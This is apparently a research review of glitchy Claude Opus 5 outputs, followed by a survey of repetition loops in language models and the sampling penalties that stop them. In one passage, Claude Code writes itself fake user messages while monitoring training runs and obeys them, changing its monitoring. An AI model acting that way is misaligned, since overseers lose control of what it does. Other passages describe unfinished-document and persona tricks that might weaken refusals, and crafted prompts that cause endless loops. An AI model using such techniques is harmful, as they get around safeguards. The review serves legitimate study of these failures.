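The subjects the open models wrote about most often make some of Opus 5's behaviour less mysterious. Programming and mathematics accounted for more than half of what GPT-OSS wrote. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, and DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. In the blog study, Opus 5 kept returning to map-makers, and a word beginning with "cartograph" appeared in the first line of 14 of 160 early answers.

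The blogger then tried unfinished titles. After "# The Cartographer of", the model filled the gap with a word for something missing, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten", in 10 of 12 answers, judged against a word list fixed in advance. After "# The Potter of" it did so in 1 of 24, and it usually invented a village instead. The blogger suggests that occupations concerned with representing things prompt ideas of absence. The reported p-value is very small, but the blogger enlarged some of the samples after seeing the first results, which makes such values look stronger than they are. Even so, a model can have a strong default subject, which makes the recurring Flask applications in the Cursor reports less surprising.

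### Continuation, confused roles or leaked text

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* first suggests that the answers were other users' prompts, then concludes that Opus 5 was behaving like a base model and completing what looked like an incomplete message. The answers to the file header support this conclusion well. The comparison with a base model is only approximate, however, because the messages Opus 5 wrote in the role of a user were full of Claude's favourite expressions, including "genuinely" and "load-bearing", which presumably come from its later training. Some forum readers did find the style more human than usual. Kwon and Zou's models had also been trained as assistants or reasoners, and they readily continued text once the template was gone. Later training evidently preserves the ability to continue text and adds conditions under which the model replies instead.

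Other evidence suggests that the model confused its own text with a user's. Austin's Nerdy Things reports that in two runs on Bedrock, the model produced a reasoning tag partway through an answer and then treated the text above the tag as a message from a user. In one run, that text was a story about learning to make mooncakes for an elderly grandmother, and it broke off mid-sentence. The model then guessed how the sentence would have ended and gave advice about the dough. Stray markers of this kind appeared in about 1% of the answers.

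Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes a related fault that has had practical consequences. While Anthropic's coding agent was monitoring training runs on its own, it sometimes wrote itself a message between checks, labelled as coming from a human, and then obeyed it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did.

Nicholls and *Opus 5 Glitch Text* both also report that Claude, when asked about a strange answer, insisted that the user had written it. Claude's claim is weak evidence, as is the Google agent's claim that its context had become crossed.

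The continuation and role confusion explanations overlap, since a model that continues a user's message is already writing in the wrong role. In the mooncake case, the model switched speakers within its own text, long after the dashes. A prompt that looks unfinished can explain how such an answer begins, but explaining the later switch also requires a weakness in keeping track of turns.

Some people thought they were reading private data. In *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, Armbruster collected answers that looked like chats by Anthropic employees and members of the public from 2024 and 2025, including requests to edit personal letters. He judged them almost certainly invented. Nicholls agrees, citing Claude's stock phrases in the supposed users' messages and the details from Nicholls's own life, which could not have come from strangers' conversations. A chat model is also trained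 on so many user messages that it can imitate one without copying any.

The blog study offers some further support. It saved a digital fingerprint of every answer, and the title "The Cartographer's Confession" turned up repeatedly, but no two stories with that title were identical. Retrieving a stored document would have produced the same text each time. This evidence comes from stories, so it does not apply directly to the apparent chat logs.

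Text that looks like a stranger's prompt can also be real text from a harmless source. In an earlier case, noperator asked Claude's research feature about the causes of the First World War and found unrelated text in the titles of 5–10% of the research tasks, including a request about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. Anthropic replied that the interface was displaying internal context and the requests were examples its staff had written for the system prompt. It said there was no privacy leak.

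Memorised training data is another possible source, and a model can reproduce it without access to other people's chats. Kwon and Zou found links to social media accounts or email addresses in an estimated 0.78% of their Llama data and 0.35% of their Qwen data. Many of the links did not work, but one degenerate text from a Llama model contained working links to somebody's Facebook and Instagram pages. Nobody has shown anything similar for Opus 5. An outsider cannot rule out that a few phrases came from its training data, but a leak between live conversations is the least likely explanation.

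### Whether safety training still held

Many of the answers in the app were disturbing. They included scenes of mental illness and self-harm, and monologues in which Claude appeared to be suffering or to resent its makers. People disagreed about whether this meant the model's safety training had stopped working.

Austin's Nerdy Things says that it had not, based on two answers. In one, Opus 5 wrote an unrequested dialogue of 7,076 tokens arguing that removing a model's constraints does not liberate it. The other came after the blogger told the model that it was Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, and had a hidden self. Opus 5 replied that no such self existed.

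Nicholls accepts part of this. In several answers, Claude invented a user who pressed it for something harmful, and whenever it then spoke as itself, it did not give in. Many of the worst answers also became milder as they went on, or ended by presenting the earlier text as fiction. But Nicholls disputes that the safety layer was intact, because the model showed distressing material that its usual persona would have left out to someone who had not asked for it. One reader of the forum post warned that people could use the trick to get around the model's restrictions.

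Part of the disagreement is about what safety training is for. The model seems to have kept refusing dangerous requests when it wrote as Claude, at least in the answers Nicholls saw. It was much less reliable at sparing readers who were unprepared for its output, and the blogger's two examples don't cover this.

Nicholls's collection cannot show how common the disturbing answers were. The saved memories were largely about delusions and AI, so the model had dark material to draw on. Many prompts also added an opening reasoning tag and a few words that invite a confession, such as "The truth is". Some confessions claimed consciousness and others denied any inner life, so they are poor evidence about the model itself.

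A separate safeguard was certainly active on Anthropic's API, where the service imposed a refusal in 10.7% of the 720 calls. The harmless title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" drew a refusal in all 12 calls. It drew none in 12 when the number was removed or when a blacksmith replaced the cartographer, and the blogger could not explain why. The service also withheld text that the model had already written. Some of these calls used 45 to 70 output tokens but displayed only a hash sign, so the visible answers understate how much the model produced.

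Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often the model complies with harmful requests sent as ordinary messages and with the same requests sent after an unfinished document. That comparison is needed to find out whether the trick weakens refusals.

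## Why a repetition loop continues once it has begun

Claude Opus 5 had already drafted a suitable reply when it began writing "Done." over and over. We need to explain both how such a loop starts and why the model does not leave it. Much of the recent evidence on both comes from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and sometimes get stuck in it.

### Loops in reasoning models

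Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. Each model tried every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

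| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, and the Qwen and OpenThinker models showed the same effect on a set of hard science questions. Looping fell as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher settings, which is why most providers of these models advise against running them at a low temperature.

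Loop rates depend on how a loop is defined. When the researchers counted any sequence of 10 that occurred 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the model needed several times. Anyone comparing loop rates from different studies therefore has to check what each one counted.

Harder problems usually produced more loops. The smallest OpenThinker model looped on 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest. But the two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, so difficulty cannot explain every loop. They often solved the problem, gave the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." without end. Since they solved easy problems more often, they had more opportunities to get stuck in this way.

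### Hard steps and easy repetition

According to Pipis and colleagues, looping had become less severe as models grew and developers improved the examples that teach them to follow instructions, but it returned with reasoning models. The instruction-following versions of Phi-4 and one Qwen model looped very little, while their reasoning versions looped often. Two other instruction-following models did loop, but less than the reasoning models related to them. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning models write much longer texts, which gives them more chances to loop.

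Developers train many small reasoning models by distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a larger teacher model. QwQ-32B was the teacher of both OpenThinker models. The smaller student looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a main cause of looping.

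One explanation starts from step-by-step reasoning, which often restates the question, checks a result again, or returns to an earlier point and starts over. These moves are easy to learn because a model can make them by looking back at what it has written. The step that would advance the solution can be much harder to learn.

Suppose the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back 30% of the time. A student that recognises the correct step will take it under greedy decoding. If the student cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, training leads it to divide the 70% equally, so each of the five gets 14%. Going back still has 30%. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, arrives at the same decision and goes back again. With n indistinguishable steps and a probability p of going back, the condition for this is

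(1 − p)/n < p

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a network with 85 million parameters to solve small mazes. In each maze, a path led from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature 0, the trained network reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. Its path kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. When the branches were shorter, the network learned which one to take and did not loop.

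Raising the temperature ended most of these loops but did not teach the network which branch was correct. In a variant whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the network succeeded in 72.25% of mazes at a temperature of 1. Its routes averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training examples consisted of random choices among the five branches until the goal was found. The network learned nearly equal probabilities but made small errors, and it tended to repeat them each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0, it visited the branch it favoured almost 12 times on average and succeeded in 44.43% of mazes. At higher temperatures, it succeeded in about 99%.

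Some of the network's tendency to repeat a branch came from what it had learned, rather than from its earlier choices being in the input. The evidence is that its second most probable branch also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never took that branch. A loop can therefore continue even if repetition does not make it stronger.

These experiments are easier to interpret than real reasoning but much simpler. Pipis and colleagues had to retrain the maze networks after another researcher found a fault in the training setup. Retraining changed some observations but not the main conclusions.

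The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two real answers by the smallest OpenThinker model. One problem asked about 12 letters grouped at random into pairs, and the model kept repeating that each word consisted of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue it at temperature 0. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. When the two models continued the text at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful new idea, compared with one of the student's 50.

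The other problem gave a different result. When the researchers cut the text off at the start of its last loop, after the student had already repeated an earlier error several times, all five of the teacher's continuations fell into the same loop. When they cut it off at an earlier point, the teacher avoided the loop every time. One example cannot establish a general rule, but it suggests that repetitive text can lead a model into a loop it would have avoided on its own.

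### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues noticed in 2019 that a phrase could become more probable as GPT-2 repeated it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement, in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They used a language model with 750 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia articles. They made the repetitive text themselves by copying a sentence up to 100 times in a row, then recorded the probability that the model assigned to every token in each copy.

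With the sentence "The file is empty.", for example, one would compare the probability of "empty" after "The file is" with its probability after "The file is empty. The file is". For a sentence s of L tokens, the average for the nth repetition is

TP(sⁿ) = (1/L) Σ_l p(x_(n,l) | all the text before it)

where x_(n,l) is the token at position l in that repetition. They also counted how many tokens had become more probable than in the first copy, and how many of those were now the model's top choice. A token that meets both conditions is one that greedy decoding would write again.

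The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens in each group had become more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

The Wikipedia and book sentences gained probability faster than the random strings and levelled off higher. Sentences that were more probable initially generally gained more from repetition. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences, which helps explain why it loops so readily. Sampling often picks a less probable wording, and a changed word also breaks the match with the earlier copies.

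The researchers supplied the repetitions, so the experiment measures how a model continues a loop, not how often one begins. The model was also small and had no training as an assistant. However, the result is consistent with later evidence from two OpenThinker answers that Pipis and colleagues examined, in which the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop had started.

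### Two loops with different exits

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a model has the same 5% chance of leaving a loop in every cycle. The loop then lasts 1/0.05 = 20 cycles on average, and it is certain to end eventually. In a second loop, the chance of leaving starts at one half, but self-reinforcement halves it after every cycle. The probability that this loop never ends is

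(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… ≈ 0.29

| Cycles completed | Still looping, 5% chance every cycle | Still looping, chance halves each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 30% |
| 20 | 36% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% |

The second kind of loop is easier to leave at first, and half end in the first cycle, but those that last several cycles almost never end. A test that stopped after five cycles would make this kind look less serious, although it is the only kind that can continue until it reaches the length limit, however high that limit is.

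Real loops need not follow either pattern. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of repetition levels off. If it levels off below 1, random sampling from the full distribution will eventually leave the loop, and small differences in that probability affect how soon. If a model repeats each token of a ten-token phrase with a probability of 99%, it departs from the phrase in about 10% of cycles. At 99.9% per token, it does so in about 1%.

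Many services don't sample from the full distribution. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the repeated token once that token's probability reaches 90%. If this is true of every token in the phrase, the chance of leaving the loop is zero, even though sampling is nominally random.

### Copying from the context

A Transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, it weights every earlier position and combines information from those positions accordingly. It can therefore find an earlier occurrence of the same words and raise the probability of whatever followed them. This is useful for names and technical terms, which a writer has to repeat exactly. It can also continue a loop, because the text that followed the same words last time is the next part of the loop.

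Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how much GPT-2 relies on this kind of copying in normal text. They took 300 Wikipedia passages in which a pair of words occurred more than once, and blocked the network's attention to the earlier occurrences. This noticeably lowered the probability of repeated words related to the passage's subject. It hardly affected repeated grammatical words and stock phrases such as "pair of", which the model could predict without the earlier occurrences. Attention to an earlier occurrence therefore raises the probability of some repeated words, though the test covered only ordinary repetition, not loops.

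The same researchers argue that models learn to loop from repetition in their training data. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how repetitive they were, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

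Texts that differ in repetition also differ in other ways, so Li and colleagues then kept the texts the same and randomly hid repeated word sequences from the network's attention during training. As a control, they hid an equal number of words chosen at random. The table shows the share of two-word sequences in greedy output that had already occurred in the same text.

| Training on Wikipedia | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity |
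|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random words hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

Hiding repeated words had by far the larger effect, and the result was similar on legal documents and web pages. This is good evidence that the network learns its tendency to repeat from repetition in normal writing. But the intervention changed both the data available to the network and how much it was trained to copy, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. The rise in perplexity makes sense if copying is often correct.

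In OPT, an older family of models, repetition fell steeply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and more slowly after that, but the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a great deal. Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on sets of instructions and answers. A set with little repetition reduced the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output from 47.79% to 15.08%, while a more repetitive set made from Wikipedia raised it to 54.10%. The sets also differed in subject and style, so repetition may not account for the whole gap.

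They regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of the same learning. The maze experiments of Pipis and colleagues support this more directly. A network trained without any looping examples kept returning to the start, but its probability of doing so did not rise. The researchers then replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the junction. In the network trained on this data, the probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop continued.

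Such a small number of looping examples had little effect at the beginning of a walk, but it mattered once the network had repeated itself, because its own text then resembled those examples. In one version of the maze at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34, and the success rate fell from 19.83% to 9.95%. The maze in which all branches were equally good needed more looping examples, one in a hundred, before the same build-up appeared. The average probability of the favourite branch in that maze then rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth.

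Training data almost certainly contain some repetitive text, since web pages and program logs can repeat a line hundreds of times. Nobody has shown how much such text contributes to loops in a current commercial model.

### The condition for a loop that never ends

A long loop may still end. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2024) proves when a loop will continue forever. The theorem applies to a model that runs at temperature 0 and reads only the most recent w tokens, where w is the size of its context window. Suppose the model's answer opens with b tokens and then repeats a cycle of c tokens. The answer will never end if and only if the cycle continues unbroken until the model has written b + c + w tokens.

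The proof relies on the model's limited context window. After b + w tokens, where b is the length of the opening and w the length of the window, the prompt and the opening have dropped out and the window contains only repetitions of the cycle. Once the model writes another cycle of c tokens, the window is identical to what it was before that cycle. At temperature 0, identical input gives identical output, so the model must write the same cycle again. Researchers call such a self-reproducing state a fixed point. With an opening of 40 tokens, a cycle of 10 and a window of 8,000, an observer would have to watch 8,050 tokens to be certain that the loop will continue.

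Few real services meet these conditions exactly. Most set a length limit, and some stop when the window is full instead of dropping the oldest text. A model can also give different answers at temperature 0, as Pipis and colleagues saw when they repeated their tests. The theorem is most useful for explaining why a loop can become stable. Once the request has left the window, nothing in the input indicates what the task was.

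Hammouri and colleagues also built prompts to produce such loops. Their method takes a cycle that a base model already repeats and puts it into a request that an assistant will follow. The prompts do not openly ask for endless repetition, which many assistants refuse to produce. In a test with 100 randomly selected tokens on five popular models, the method succeeded for 97% of the tokens with GPT-4o and 19% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A user of a commercial service can see only that a model kept repeating until the service cut it off, so these rates do not show that the answers would never have ended.

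In another experiment, the researchers used an automated search to find three-token prompts that would cause non-halting output from Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the search for 10,000 randomly chosen two-token cycles, and 1,512 of the resulting prompts worked. A prompt of only three tokens can therefore be enough to start a loop. The results are two years old, and Google and Meta told the researchers at the time that they knew about the problem, so current versions of these assistants may respond differently.

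### Attention during a persistent loop

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined attention while loops were forming. They used five reasoning models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and sorted the answers into four groups: direct answers; useful reflection; excessive reflection, which keeps returning to the same doubts in different words; and persistent loops, which repeat the words themselves.

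An answer is a persistent loop by their definition if it meets two conditions. It must reach the length limit without ending, and its repetition score must be at least 2. To calculate the score, they find the most frequent sequence of two words or tokens and divide its count by the number of such sequences in the answer. They divide that share by the average for normal answers. They do the same for sequences of three and four and take the largest of the three ratios:

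ρ(y) = max over n = 2, 3, 4 of r_n(y) / r̄_n

Suppose the most frequent three-token sequence makes up 0.4% of a normal answer on average. In an answer that repeats one 20-token phrase throughout, each sequence in the phrase makes up about 5%, which gives a ratio of 12.5. But an answer whose most frequent sequence makes up 0.8% also passes, with a ratio of exactly 2. The second condition is therefore fairly easy to meet, and much of the filtering depends on the length limit. The "Done." answer would not qualify, because Claude left the loop and gave its reply.

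Zhang and colleagues used prompts designed to produce loops reliably. Some contained a string that attackers had found by searching for text that causes repetition. In others, the researchers asked the model to justify a wrong answer or left out a fact it needed. A looping answer ran to the limit of about 16,000 tokens, while normal answers averaged between 1,184 and 2,120 tokens, depending on the model. A looping answer was therefore roughly 8 to 14 times as long as a normal one.

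The researchers report that as a loop develops, attention shifts towards the text the model has recently written. This would fit the copying explanation, but the paper defines its main measure inconsistently. The name and description refer to attention on the prompt, whereas the formula adds up attention on the generated text. In an appendix, they interpret a sharp rise in this measure for GLM-4.7-Flash as attention to words in the prompt. The direction of the shift is therefore less certain than the paper's summary suggests.

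A classifier based on these attention patterns usually gave a warning before visible repetition. With prompts that lacked a necessary fact, it reached 50% confidence after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began after about 4,450. A loop may therefore start to form long before a reader could notice it. But a loop does not always follow a warning. On prompts that asked the model to justify a wrong answer, the classifier labelled all of GLM-4.7-Flash's answers as excessive reflection, although none of them looped.

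Zhang and colleagues then altered attention during generation to resemble the pattern in normal answers. The average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and average accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Because they changed attention directly, this is stronger evidence for its role than the correlation alone. Still, nearly three quarters of the loops remained, and they reported no comparison with an arbitrary change of the same size. They tested only loops they had deliberately induced, because spontaneous ones were too rare to collect in large numbers.

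### Unusual input as a trigger

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary input, so a loop does not require an unusual prompt. Pipis and colleagues used contest problems, and Li and colleagues used passages of normal prose.

Some unusual prompts can cause a repetition loop. Hammouri and colleagues first noticed the problem when they sent random, nonsensical queries to a system that looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model kept repeating the same cycle of tokens. They don't report how often those queries caused loops, and their later experiments used prompts they had constructed or searched for. The 1,512 successful prompts found by searching are therefore little evidence of how often a random string would cause a loop.

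Zhang and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison between odd and readable input. Prompts with a specially chosen string caused loops in 34.4% of cases on average across the five models, but the rate was 80% for GLM-4.7-Flash and zero for both QwQ-32B and Qwen3.6-27B. Readable questions that lacked a necessary fact caused loops in 60.8% of cases. The models ran at temperature 0 in this test, which favours looping. Even so, being unable to make progress seems to have mattered more than strange characters in the prompt. Ivgi and colleagues also found repetition when they asked older models for lists that could not be completed.

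A pasted binary file could create the same difficulty. If the request has disappeared and the remaining text has no clear meaning, the model may have no obvious next step, and repeating an earlier remark could become the most probable continuation. The file might also contain a long run of one byte value, so the context would already include repetition before the model wrote anything. Xu and colleagues' results on random strings suggest that even a meaningless pattern becomes easier to continue after it has occurred several times.

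Both ideas are inferences. Chat models are trained to reply to a message instead of extending it, and the small models that received a garbled PDF responded that they could not read it. None of these studies compared looping rates for binary files and ordinary documents of the same length.

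## Sampling rules and model edits that stop loops

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell into a repetition loop while working as an agent in Cursor. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) published a screenshot of it in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* as evidence that such loops, though uncommon, still occurred in leading commercial products. They did not investigate how the loop began or connect it to binary input. Their remedy changes how a service picks tokens. Other researchers have altered a model's stored attention data or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most of this work measures repetition, so it provides little direct evidence about fluent answers that have nothing to do with the request.

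### Lowering the score of every used token

The ordinary repetition penalty, which dates from 2019, lowers the score u of every token that has already appeared. With a penalty strength of r, the rule is

u′ = u / r if u is positive, and u′ = u × r if u is negative

A repetition penalty of 1 changes nothing. Suppose a model keeps writing "Done" and the next token can only be "Done" again, with a score of 6, or a word it hasn't used, with a score of 4. At a temperature of 1, the probability of another "Done" is 88%. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the score of "Done" to about 4.6 and its probability to 65%.

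The penalty's effect depends on where zero falls on the model's score scale. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that this position has no meaning for the model's predictions. Adding the same number to every score leaves the original probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of the penalty. The same penalty would reduce the probability of "Done" from 88% to 16% if the scores were 16 and 14, but only to 85% if they were −1 and −3. The penalty also doesn't depend on how often a token has appeared, so a token used once gets the same penalty as one used 500 times.

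Raising the penalty can itself cause long incoherent output, because good text has to reuse many tokens. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, for the same long Rust program 30 times. They found no corrupted code without a penalty or with a penalty of 1.15. At 1.30, 22 of the 30 answers ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, and at least 20 of those contained corrupted code. Rust programs print text with a command called `writeln!`, and once the penalty had made that name unlikely, the model wrote the nonexistent `writable!` instead. The penalty also spoiled ordinary sentences, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The damage depends on the model, since the 31-billion-parameter Gemma finished all 30 programs at every setting, and the test used only one prompt.

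Ginart and colleagues saw a similar effect in reasoning models. At a penalty of 1.5, the strongest they tried, up to 45.5% of R1-Distill-14B's answers to a set of hard science questions became degenerate. They also tested the frequency penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier use of a token. Over the thousands of tokens that reasoning can take, this penalty makes common words almost unusable. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and a temperature of 0, QwQ-32B repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then did the same with another.

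Neither penalty removes the reason a model loops. For example, a model that cannot find the next step in a proof still cannot find it when the words it keeps repeating become less likely. The penalties also would not help with fluent but unrelated text, which may not repeat anything. If a service also penalises tokens from the prompt, the answer could become less likely to use the user's terms.

### Loops that a penalty cannot break

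Chen and Wang call a repeated token locked when nucleus sampling leaves no alternative to it. For a threshold p above one half, this happens once the token's probability reaches p. A penalty that can never subtract more than D from a score only raises that bar, to

1 / (1 + e^(−D) × (1 − p)/p)

For p = 0.9, a maximum penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 90% to 96.1%, and a maximum of 3 raises it to 99.45%. Since self-reinforcement can push the probability of a repeated phrase higher than that, a penalty may slow a loop at first and then have no effect.

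To see how often this happens, Chen and Wang gave eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, texts that repeated a sentence or other short span up to 200 times. They calculated whether each span was still locked during the last ten repetitions. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of the spans, depending on the model. Subtracting 1 from the score of every token already used still left 77% to 100% locked in ten of the models. Sampling from the full distribution locked none.

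An unlocked loop can still last a long time. When Qwen3-4B sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 0.6, it looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 answers to prompts for structured output, such as tables and JSON. With its developers' recommended settings, which include nucleus sampling, it did so in 59. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the number to 24, and Llama 3.1 8B had no such loops at that temperature. But Llama produced only 46.7% of the items the prompts asked for, down from 66.1% with its recommended settings.

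### Penalising the continuation of a repeated passage

A more selective rule leaves most used words alone and acts only on the token that would continue a repeated passage. Ginart and colleagues borrowed the search for such passages from Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a file by replacing repeated text with a pointer to an earlier copy. Before each new token, their method looks for the end of the answer, up to 32 tokens, in the 512 tokens before it. Suppose it finds a match of l tokens at a distance of d. It then gives every candidate token a value in bits, based on how much space the compressor would need to store it:

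| Candidate token | Value in bits |
|---|---|
| Does not occur in the 512 tokens | log2 V, where V is the vocabulary size |
| Last occurred δ tokens back, but does not continue the match | log2 δ |
| Continues the match | log2(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l × d)) − 1 |

The method multiplies this value by 0.15 and adds it to the token's score. If the last 20 tokens match a passage 30 tokens back, the token that continues the match loses about 0.15. A token last used 64 tokens back gains 0.9, and an unused token from a vocabulary of 128,000 gains 2.5. The LZ penalty therefore works mainly by raising the scores of other tokens. In the formula, the length of the match changes the value by at most one bit, or 0.15 in the score, although Ginart and colleagues write that the penalty grows quickly with length.

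Ginart and colleagues tested it on QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B with science questions and contest mathematics, allowing up to 24,000 tokens per answer. Degenerate repetition fell to effectively zero, even at a temperature of 0, without lowering accuracy. The best ordinary repetition penalties still left rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures. The extra computation slowed generation by at most 0.55%. They counted an answer as degenerate only if it contained a string that occurred at least 20 times and another model judged it a malfunction, so the result does not cover answers that repeat an idea in new words.

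The LZ penalty can also lower a repeated token's score by at most about 2.7 relative to an unused token's. By Chen and Wang's formula, a repeated token with a probability above about 99.6% before the penalty would still be chosen every time at the nucleus threshold of 0.95 that Ginart and colleagues used. The method probably works by interrupting loops before repeated tokens become that likely.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", has a penalty that grows much faster. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, an independent researcher, proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models now include it. If the last n tokens match an earlier passage, DRY lowers the score of the token that followed that passage:

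u′ = u − λ × β^(n − a), for n of at least a

In llama.cpp, one of these programs, the defaults are λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and a = 2, which give a penalty of 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. In the "Done" example, a five-token match would cut the probability of repeating from 88% to 9%. Adding the same number to both scores would not change this result.

Some text has to repeat, such as speakers' names or the fields of a table. DRY therefore stops matching when it reaches a sequence breaker, which by default is a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. It never penalises the breakers.

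*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY with older methods on 16,566 answers from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its main measure was the share of tokens that extended a repeated passage of at least four tokens.

| Method | Tokens that extend a repeated passage | Average loop-free length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 100 |
| Placebo | 12.1% | 88 |
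| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 135 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 137 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 107 |

DRY reduced the main measure by 47%. The placebo intervened as often as DRY, but regardless of whether passages matched, and had almost no effect. This is good evidence that DRY works by finding repeated passages. However, the last column shows that the older penalties kept text free of loops for longer than DRY did. The main measure also includes harmless repetition, so the number of runaway answers may not have fallen by 47%.

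Human readers compared answers generated with DRY to unpenalised answers 600 times. On avoiding loops, they preferred the DRY answer in 48% of comparisons, saw no difference in 45% and preferred the unpenalised answer in 7%.

Studies disagree on how much DRY harms useful text. Weidmann and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B did about as well with DRY as without it on three general benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chen and Wang used smaller models and found that DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and a harder mathematics test by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the many expressions that a derivation has to reuse. Model size may explain the disagreement, but nobody has run the same test on both sizes. DRY also interferes with requests for exact repetition. In Chen and Wang's tests, it reduced the success rate on these requests from over 90%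 to about 10%.

The LZ penalty and DRY prevent copying but do not address why the model had no better continuation. Preventing copying may be enough when a model has finished its answer and only repeats the closing line, as the two Phi-4 reasoning models often did. Neither would have helped much with the invented software projects in the Cursor video case, because those answers did not loop.

### DRY's blind spot

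Sequence breakers protect formatting, but they also protect some loops. Suppose a model writes the same JSON record over and over. Quotation marks and colons divide the record into short pieces, so DRY never counts a match longer than one piece, even if the whole record has appeared a hundred times. If the longest run of tokens between breakers is g, the penalty cannot exceed

λ × β^(g − 1 − a)

For g = 6, the default settings give a maximum penalty of 4.3. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, a token then stays locked if the model gives it a probability of about 99.85% or more. For g = 8, the maximum penalty is 13.1, which is usually enough to break the lock.

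Chen and Wang tested this prediction by inserting colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. Of the sentences that nucleus sampling had locked, DRY left 61% locked when a colon followed every six tokens and 0.2% when one followed every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked every sentence. When they let six models write freely, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers.

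Their repair counts repetitions as well as measuring their length. It searches the previous 4,096 tokens for occurrences of the same 24 tokens, ignoring breakers, and counts how often the same token followed. The penalty is 0.8 at the second such occurrence and triples with each further one, so a loop soon becomes improbable, however short its lines are. On 1,800 structured answers from five models, 319 loops reached the length limit with the recommended settings, 150 with DRY, and none with DRY plus the count. With the count but without DRY's length rule, one loop reached the limit and accuracy in mathematics returned to normal.

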